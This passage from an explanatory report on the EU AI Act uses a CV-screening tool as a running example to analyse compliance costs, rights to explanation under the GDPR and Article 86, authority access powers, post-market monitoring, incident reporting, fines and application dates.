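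Other critics consider the duties too expensive. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that a company building a quality management system from scratch would pay much more, €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

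Both estimates can be right. A medical device manufacturer already has a quality management system and only needs to extend it, while a start-up with one CV tool could spend more on such a system than the tool is worth. Both forecasts predate the final law, so they are a weak guide to actual costs, but they explain why people in different industries disagree so strongly about the burden. They also support the decision to simplify the quality management duty, the largest fixed cost, for small companies.

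The legal scholar Martin Ebers makes a more basic criticism in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not. The Act sorts systems into fixed categories, based on little evidence of how much harm each use causes and without weighing that harm against the benefits. For example, a CV-screening tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list, and the same duties apply whether a bakery uses it to choose among 20 applicants or a chain uses it on two million.

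Jacobs and colleagues find a similar weakness in the rules for AI inside products. Such a system is high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, and legislators wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. Whether the AI counts as high-risk can therefore depend on how hazardous the product is in general rather than on what the AI might do wrong. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors and so has a stake in the matter, but their point about the legal test holds regardless.

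A fixed list does have a strong advantage, because vendors can tell in advance whether the law covers their products. If vendors had to estimate their own risk to learn which duties applied, many would estimate low. Ebers thinks the Commission can correct much of the problem through guidelines and updates to the list, without a new law.

The Digital Omnibus instead adjusted the duties by company size. That helps the firms for which compliance costs most, but a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A company of ten people can sell a CV tool to 500 employers, and a biased ranking hurts their applicants as much as one from a company of ten thousand. It is fair to let such a vendor fill in simpler forms but not to let it run fewer tests, and the Commission's form and guidelines will have to maintain that distinction.

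## What must people and authorities be told, and when is an explanation owed?

The vendor's technical file goes to the authorities, so a rejected applicant cannot read it. Some other rules require only that she be told AI is involved, while others entitle her to an explanation of the decision. Her strongest right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than from the AI Act.

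### Notice for the public

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left most of this article unchanged. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. A provider whose system generates images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The mark need not be visible, and it must be as reliable as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

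The European Union gave providers four extra months to add these marks to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. That period ended on 2 December 2026.

Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deep fake, and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

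Article 50 does not help an applicant when a tool only ranks her CV, because the tool neither interacts with her nor generates content. If the vendor added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, Article 50 would entitle her to know that it was a machine, but not how it scored her answers.

Under Article 26, from 2 December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Including systems that only help closes the loophole in New York's law, which covers only tools that play the predominant role in a decision. Employers must also inform their workers and the workers' representatives before using such a system at the workplace, for example to choose whom to promote.

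Article 26 does not require the employer to name the AI tool. An applicant told only that "we use AI in recruitment" cannot look the tool up in the EU database. Adding the name would take the employer almost no effort.

### What the employer must be able to interpret

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy and the foreseeable risks. They must also report, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups.

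Under Article 14, a recruiter who oversees a hiring tool must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Awareness may not be enough, given how often people in the CV-screening experiment followed biased recommendations. The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for hiring.

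A recruiter who opens only the top 30 CVs can't correct the tool's mistakes about the other 370. She could check for such mistakes by also reading 30 of the rejected CVs, chosen at random. If one in ten of the 370 deserved a place on the shortlist, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Article 14 does not require this check, but it would give the employer some evidence about good candidates the tool rejects, which is otherwise very hard to get.

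Legal scholars disagree about whether these two articles require explainable models. On the strict reading, nobody can interpret a score without knowing what produced it, so interpretable models would have to replace opaque ones. Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues at the European Commission argued in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that it neither required explanation methods nor banned opaque models.

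The final wording mostly supports them. The amended text requires instructions on a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable" (set out in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That phrase would make little sense if every high-risk system had to have this ability. Article 14 likewise refers to the interpretation methods "available". An employer can also usefully interpret a score without seeing inside the model. It needs to know that 46 is a prediction of first-year performance, how large the typical error is, and that the prediction is less reliable for people who trained abroad.

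The strict reading is still partly right, because a vendor that supplied only a number, without saying what it measured or when to distrust it, would break Article 13 however accurate the number was.

The Act doesn't clearly require the vendor to help the employer explain decisions to applicants. Article 13 sets the degree of transparency the vendor must provide by reference to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the employer's duty to explain is in Article 86, outside that section. An employer should therefore make sure its contract obliges the vendor to help it answer applicants.

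### When a ranking counts as a decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it already protects people whom CV-screening tools reject. It also applies to older tools that the AI Act's high-risk duties won't cover.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

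An employer might reply that its tool only ranks people and that a recruiter makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision. Had the Court agreed, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

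The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's account that an insufficient score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The law firm Michalsons says the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

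The 370 applicants whose CVs nobody opens have an even stronger argument than OQ, because no person considered their cases. Someone ranked 25th, whose CV a recruiter read carefully, has a much weaker argument. That would probably change if the recruiter simply invited the first ten people on the list.

The employer must also fit one of the exceptions, or the automatic rejection is unlawful, however well the employer explains it. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities accept that automatic sifting may be necessary when a firm receives tens of thousands of applications. Necessity is hard to argue with 400 applications, since a recruiter could skim them all in a few days. Consent is also hard to rely on, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse.

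### A phone contract for €10 a month

Scholars disputed for years whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in its non-binding preamble, and they read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

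The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret.

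The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent her nothing further.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because her credit standing was very good according to the information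 she had received, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. Its answer had several parts:

- CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case.
- The agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.
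- A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the processing does not excuse the agency from explaining it.
- The national court may find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it must explain the difference.

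A firm that claims a trade secret must now hand the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country may not decide this balance in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation, partly because a good one may spare them from disclosing technical details to an authority.

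The words "actually applied" matter most for AI. They imply that an explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account from a second model that imitates the first should not be enough. Yet the Court also suggested that it might be enough to state how different data would change the result. Such a statement can be accurate and still reveal little about the procedure.

The ruling leaves this tension unresolved because the obstacle in CK's case was secrecy. The agency had a formula, and an expert could say which parts of it to disclose. With a large neural network, nobody can give a complete and readable account of the principles it applies. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse puts the legal risk on the firm that chose such a model, though it doesn't ban these models. A scorecard vendor can answer the same request by sending the scorecard with a short note.

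CK's experience also supports Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's 2017 argument that a right to an explanation may be the wrong remedy because it puts the burden on individuals. More than five years passed between her first court victory and the ruling from Luxembourg, after which the case went back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, and a rejected job applicant would find the post filled well before the case ended.

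### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Several conditions apply:

- The system must have one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. Safety components of critical infrastructure are excluded.
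- The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would therefore usually have to seek an explanation under other laws.

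Article 86's main advance over the GDPR is that it also covers partly automated decisions. The applicant ranked 25th can request an explanation even if a recruiter read her CV closely, as long as the ranking contributed to the outcome. A firm can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person a real part in the decision, but it should still have to explain what the machine contributed.

The phrase "main elements" is less clear. In the article, it refers to the employer's decision rather than the model's calculation, so an employer could probably comply by stating which criteria counted and how the ranking affected the decision. That is closer to the justification that Babic and colleagues recommend than to an explanation of how the network works. A court could still demand more, since the explanation must also be "meaningful".

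EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86 if they comply with EU law. A blanket exception for trade secrets, like Austria's, would probably not comply. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The applicant in 212th place would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR, and the one in 25th place on Article 86.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027. The better reading is that the right does not yet cover CV tools, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market by that later date, and the exemption covers their "operators", which includes employers. One could argue that the right already applies, since a CV tool is "listed in Annex III".

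Because of the same exemption, many applicants will still lack this right long after 2027. According to the amending law's preamble, a vendor may keep selling copies of an existing model under the old rules as long as its design stays the same.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has already received questions about Article 86, in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). A telephone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic billing falls under Article 86. The Sofia court hearing the case put 17 questions to the Court of Justice, including whether a judge may demand the source code and the algorithm.

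The case is a poor test of Article 86 because calculating a phone bill is not among the uses in Annex III, and a program that multiplies minutes by a price may not be an AI system at all. The Sofia court also asked its questions in November 2024, long before Article 86 applied. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, likewise concludes that neither this case nor a second one can succeed under Article 86 yet.

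One question in the second reference, which EU Law Radar reproduces, is whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by verifying the system's result with professional skill and experience. The wording of Article 86 suggests that this is not enough, because a person who is told only that an expert found the result correct still does not know what role the system played or which elements counted in the decision.

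### A reply to the applicant in 212th place

The table shows a reply the employer could send. As before, the applicant has seven years of experience and a career break, and she scores 46. In this example, the last person on the shortlist scored 64.

| The employer's reply | What entitles her to it |
|---|---|
| "Software ranked all 400 applications. Our recruiters read only the top 30, and nobody read yours." | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h). From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act also requires notice that the employer uses such a system, without her having to ask. |
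| "It recorded seven years of experience, a degree in accounting and a break of 14 months. Please tell us if any of this is wrong." | GDPR, Article 15(1), which gives her access to her own data so that she can check them. |
| "You scored 46 and came 212th." | The same right, which extends to data that the firm generates about her. |
| "The software predicts first-year performance ratings and learned from 3,000 past employees. More experience usually raises a score and a break usually lowers it, but the size of each effect depends on the rest of the CV." | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interprets it: the procedure and principles actually applied. |
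| "The last person on the shortlist scored 64. With no break and eight years of experience, you would have scored 65." | The same article. The Court suggested this form of explanation but did not make it compulsory. |
| "You may ask a recruiter to review your application, comment on the result and contest it." | GDPR, Article 22(3), if the employer relies on the exception for contracts or consent. |

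The applicant ranked 25th would receive a different reply: "Your CV went to a recruiter because of your ranking. She turned you down because the post involves managing a team and your CV mentions no such experience." Once Article 86 applies to the tool, it entitles the applicant to both pieces of information.

The line about 65 points is the most useful and the easiest for the employer to manipulate. At the earlier example's rate of 1.5 points a year for someone with a career break, she could also have reached 64 with another 12 years of experience. The employer could truthfully tell her only that, and she would not suspect that the break had lowered her score by 16 points. She needs to know this if she wants to argue that the tool disadvantages women. A better rule would let applicants choose a few changes for the employer to test. Rerunning the model takes seconds, although a limit on requests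 would be sensible to stop people from reconstructing the whole tool.

Even the full reply would not show how often the tool shortlists men and women. The employer may have those figures from the vendor's instructions, but neither Article 86 nor the Court's ruling entitles an individual to statistics about other people. She would normally need an authority to investigate whether her case is part of a pattern.

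### What authorities can demand

National market surveillance authorities can see far more than applicants can. Article 74 gives them full access, including remote access, to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need this for their work. An authority could use these data to check the vendor's reported results for men and women.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. This restriction matters less for a learned model, because the source code trains and runs the network, but most of what the network has learned is in its parameters, which Article 74 does not mention. To examine the network's internal activity, an authority would have to argue that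 the parameters count as code or documentation.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III. Since the Digital Omnibus, they have to request these through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power. If the documents do not show whether a tool discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Such a test could give the applicant in 212th place the comparison between men and women that she could not get through her own request.

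All these authorities must protect trade secrets and may request only the data they strictly need. These safeguards make it easier to justify giving the authorities information that a vendor would not have to publish.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a broader power under the new Article 75a. It may order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and to keep any data and documents it considers necessary. An order to keep data could be especially useful, since companies may otherwise be free to delete a system's logs after six months.

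This power covers only the systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A company that sold a CV tool based on its own large language model would answer to the AI Office, while a vendor that licensed the same model for its CV tool would answer to a national authority. If that authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

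A company ordered to explain can tell the Office only what it knows. If nobody knows why the network penalises a career break more heavily in one CV than in another, the Office will learn more by using its right of access to run the tool on altered CVs.

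## What does the AI Act require once a system is in use?

A vendor can put a CV tool on the European market without outside testing, so the AI Act depends heavily on people noticing problems after the sale. The employer must monitor the tool, the vendor must collect performance data and correct faults, and a market surveillance authority can take the tool off the market. These duties apply to new hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

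### From the employer to the authority

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions when using and monitoring the tool, and to keep its logs. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters use it as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. "Risk" here includes harm to fundamental rights, and counts only if it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the tool's purpose.

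Article 72 requires the vendor to follow a written monitoring plan. The vendor must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool exists, and check that it still meets the requirements that applied before the sale. But employers hold much of this data, and the Act does not clearly oblige them to hand it over, so the vendor needs a contract that requires them to.

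If the vendor has reason to believe that the tool no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell its customers. A withdrawal stops further sales, and a recall also takes back copies already sold. If the tool presents a risk, the vendor must also investigate the cause and inform the authority.

Under Article 79, an authority that suspects such a risk must evaluate the tool, and must cooperate with the national equality body if the risk involves discrimination. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the vendor does not act, the authority can ban the tool in its own country. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other member states must restrict the tool too.

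Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement in the Act but still presents a risk. This makes it an outcome rule, since a vendor with perfect documentation may still have to change its product. However, the authority must first find the harm, and it will often depend on the vendor to report it.

### What the vendor must report, and how fast

Article 73 requires vendors to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

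- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The vendor must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The table shows the maximum time allowed, counted from when the vendor (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

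| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including infringements of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |

A vendor that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

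The Commission had to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It missed that date and published a draft the following month, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), with several points still blank. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which takes account of the July 2026 amendments.

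Under the draft's broad reading of "malfunction", a system malfunctions if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Indirect harm also counts. In one of the European Commission's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed. The draft also gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

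The Commission's draft is much narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. It would make an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale", a phrase that is not in the Act's definition. The Commission reasons, sensibly, that authorities could not handle a report about every unfair rejection. But the draft does not specify how many people must be affected, and a vendor that would rather not report a case will be tempted to set the number high.

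### The CV tool turns against older applicants

Suppose a vendor starts selling its tool in January 2028. Soon 200 employers each use it for one vacancy a month, and each vacancy has 400 applicants and 30 places on the shortlist. A quarter of the applicants are over 50, and at first 7.5% of them reach the shortlist, the same rate as for younger applicants. That summer, many younger applicants start using a new writing assistant, and the model scores its phrasing highly. The vendor has changed nothing, but the rate for older applicants falls to 5% and the rate for younger ones rises to 8.3%.

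| Data examined | Over-50s shortlisted | Younger applicants shortlisted | z (above 1.96 suggests more than chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vacancy | 5 of 100 | 25 of 300 | 1.1 |
| All 200 vacancies in a month | 1,000 of 20,000 | 5,000 of 60,000 | 15.5 |

At equal rates, 1,500 older applicants would have reached a shortlist, so 500 people a month are losing a place. Hardly anyone can see this. Article 85 lets an applicant complain to the authority, but she knows only that one employer turned her down. The recruiter sees 30 good CVs, five of them from people over 50 rather than the seven or eight expected at equal rates. An employer would have to combine about seven such vacancies to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and it probably won't try unless comparing age groups is part of the vendor's instructions.

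The vendor could detect the gap in the first month if its customers shared their results. Age is also easier to check than ethnicity, because it is not among the special categories of data that EU law protects most strictly, and the year someone left school gives a fair estimate. But if the monitoring plan covers only overall accuracy, the vendor may see little change, because the tool still fills every shortlist with plausible candidates.

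Suppose that the vendor does find the gap. It must then decide whether to report it, and its lawyers could raise several doubts:

- **Did the tool malfunction?** If the technical documentation promised similar results for all ages, it clearly did. If the documentation gave only an overall accuracy figure, the vendor could say that the tool works as described. That defence is weak, because the draft guidance also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction.
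- **Did anyone infringe the law?** EU law bans age discrimination in employment but allows some differences in treatment that serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A vendor might say that only a court can decide this. Here the justification looks poor, since the phrasing of a CV says little about how well most people would do the job.
- **Is the scale large enough?** Across all its customers it surely is, but an employer that looks only at its own vacancy sees a shortfall of two or three people.
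- **Is the deadline 15 days or two?** If the vendor's customers are in three or more countries, this could be a widespread infringement. But the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so the vendor can't be sure. The safe course is to send an incomplete report within two days.

Article 20 also requires the vendor to act, even if the problem is small in scale. If the tool no longer complies, the vendor must correct it, and if the tool presents a risk, the vendor must tell the authority. The draft guidance would be more useful if it said so, because a vendor might otherwise conclude that an infringement too small for Article 73 can be kept private.

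An honest vendor will want to retrain the model at once, but doing so could destroy the evidence. The European Commission's examples of changes that could hinder an investigation include overwriting training data and modifying log files. The vendor should therefore save the current model and a sample of the affected applications before correcting anything. The authority could then run both versions on the same CVs to see whether the correction worked.

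The deadlines in Article 73 run from the moment somebody becomes aware of the incident, which makes them easier on a careless vendor. A vendor that never compares age groups may never become aware of an incident, and so may never miss a deadline. Monitoring so little would probably breach Article 72, but an authority would discover that only by asking for the vendor's monitoring plan.

### What reports on medical devices reveal

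Article 73 has no track record yet, but American medical device manufacturers have had a similar reporting duty for decades. They must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the database for 823 AI devices and found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor (275), accounted for 594 of them. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but this contradicts its own table, where the four product codes with the most reports account for 776, or 82%.

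Even 82% is a striking concentration, but it does not show that those products are the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may report problems more diligently. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm either, because the database does not record how often people use each device.

The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with about 13%. Two reports recorded a death, but the text of each indicated that the device had not caused it.

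*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives a better idea of what such reports miss. It traced 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices manufacturers had published through regulators in 18 European countries.

| Reports or notices found | Devices | Later or earlier recalled | Share recalled |
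|---|---|---|---|
| In both sources | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| In one source | 61 | 13 | 21% |
| In neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Reports are useful, since devices with a report or notice were about ten times as likely to be recalled as those without. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither, so an authority should not treat an absence of reports as evidence of safety. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke a reporting rule, because a manufacturer can find a fault through its own tests before it harms a patient.

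Better compliance would not solve the whole problem, because some faults cannot be detected from a report about a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If she turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients that same figure and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong.

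Discrimination by a CV-screening tool is the same kind of fault, because nobody has an incident to report until someone compares thousands of results. A duty to report incidents works much better for events such as a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist.

### The monitoring plan after the Digital Omnibus

Babic and colleagues propose regular reporting as a remedy. Manufacturers would update the FDA every three months on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use their devices. They would also check how the devices perform for different groups. For the CV tool, a quarterly table of shortlisting rates by age and sex would show the gap without anyone having to decide that an incident had occurred.

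Such a table would fit naturally in the monitoring plan in Article 72. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the preamble, this gives providers more flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation.

It is reasonable to let vendors choose how they monitor their systems, because a power grid controller and a CV-screening tool fail in different ways. Letting them choose which results to report makes less sense, because they can leave out unfavourable comparisons. The Commission could still include a standard table for hiring tools in the voluntary template, and authorities could ask vendors that omit it to explain why. Vendors will have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the date their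 duties begin.

### When the AI Office is in charge

If a vendor builds its CV tool on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, the AI Office, not a national authority, supervises the vendor. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended articles, which also set out how the Office can enforce the rules.

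Such a vendor would report the age gap to the Office. The Office would pass the information to the authority in the vendor's home country, although the rejected applicants might live elsewhere. The employers would remain under their own national authorities, so an authority in Spain could investigate how a Spanish employer used the tool but would have to ask the Office to investigate the vendor. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and in the example another 2,000 older applicants could lose a place in that time.

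Once it opens a case, the Office can inspect a company's premises, order corrections, impose fines and recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. It can also accept commitments from the company and make them binding. The vendor might promise, for example, to retrain the tool within a month and publish shortlisting rates by age for three years. The Office can reopen the case if the vendor breaks its promise or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially.

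Commitments can help applicants sooner than a long dispute would, but the Office closes the case without deciding whether the vendor broke the law. This leaves rejected applicants with less to rely on if they seek compensation.

A company that ignores the Office faces periodic penalties, which accumulate daily until it complies. The limit is "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The sensible reading of this clumsy wording is 5% of an average day's turnover, since 5% of annual turnover every day would add up to the whole year's turnover in 20 days. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so it would pay up to €500,000 for each day of delay.

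### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 20 and 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

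For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, but only for the last two rows. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for failing to correct its CV tool, down from €15 million, but still up to €35 million for selling a prohibited system.

An authority could fine a vendor with a turnover of €4 million at most €120,000 for failing to correct the tool. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is no more than €6,000, which is probably less than the cost of proper monitoring. The threat of having the tool withdrawn should matter more, because the vendor could lose its only product.

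Article 99 does not include Articles 72 and 73 in its list of duties that carry the €15 million fine. National authorities can sometimes get around this, because the quality management system required by Article 17 must include monitoring and reporting procedures, and member states must set penalties for every breach of the Act. But the fine for a late report could vary by country. The AI Office, by contrast, can apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to breaches of any applicable provision under Article 75c.

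### When the duties start

Published sources give different dates for when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts, and describes it as earlier than the date set before the amendments. Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

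The disagreement comes from the wording of Article 113, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Digital Omnibus did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes.

In practice, the later dates apply, for the same reason as with the right to an explanation in Article 86. Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. It would also be odd if vendors had to report incidents now for systems that Article 111 will exempt later.

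| System | When Articles 72 and 73 take effect |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| New system covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a toy or lift | 2 August 2028 |
| System covered by Section B of Annex I, such as a car or aircraft | Not directly; the law on that product governs it |
| Machinery, which the Digital Omnibus moved to Section B | Not directly; equivalent rules under machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028 |
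| Older system whose design has not changed significantly | Never, with the exception below |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires reports of physical harm. The amended Article 111 overrides the dates for older systems that still appear in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, including 31 December 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

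According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for other parts of the Act: prohibited practices, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal action over prohibited practices by April 2026, but national authorities did not yet have the power to check compliance or impose fines. No vendor can yet have paid a fine for neglecting its duties under Articles 72 and 73. Until December 2027, an authority that wants to stop a CV tool from disadvantaging older applicants will have to use discrimination or data protection law.

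## How are makers of general-purpose AI models held to account in the EU?

Vendors of CV tools have until December 2027 to comply, but companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties mostly require a company to study its model's risks, reduce them and report on them. None sets a numerical result that a model must achieve, because such a rule is hard to write for general-purpose models.

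### A model with no single use

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. If a restaurant uses such a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, a regulator could limit the share of orders it gets wrong. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, one mistake could kill a customer, and the limit on wrong orders would not prevent it. An outcome rule covers only problems that someone has identified in advance and can measure, so it can miss problems that arise as people keep finding new uses for these models.

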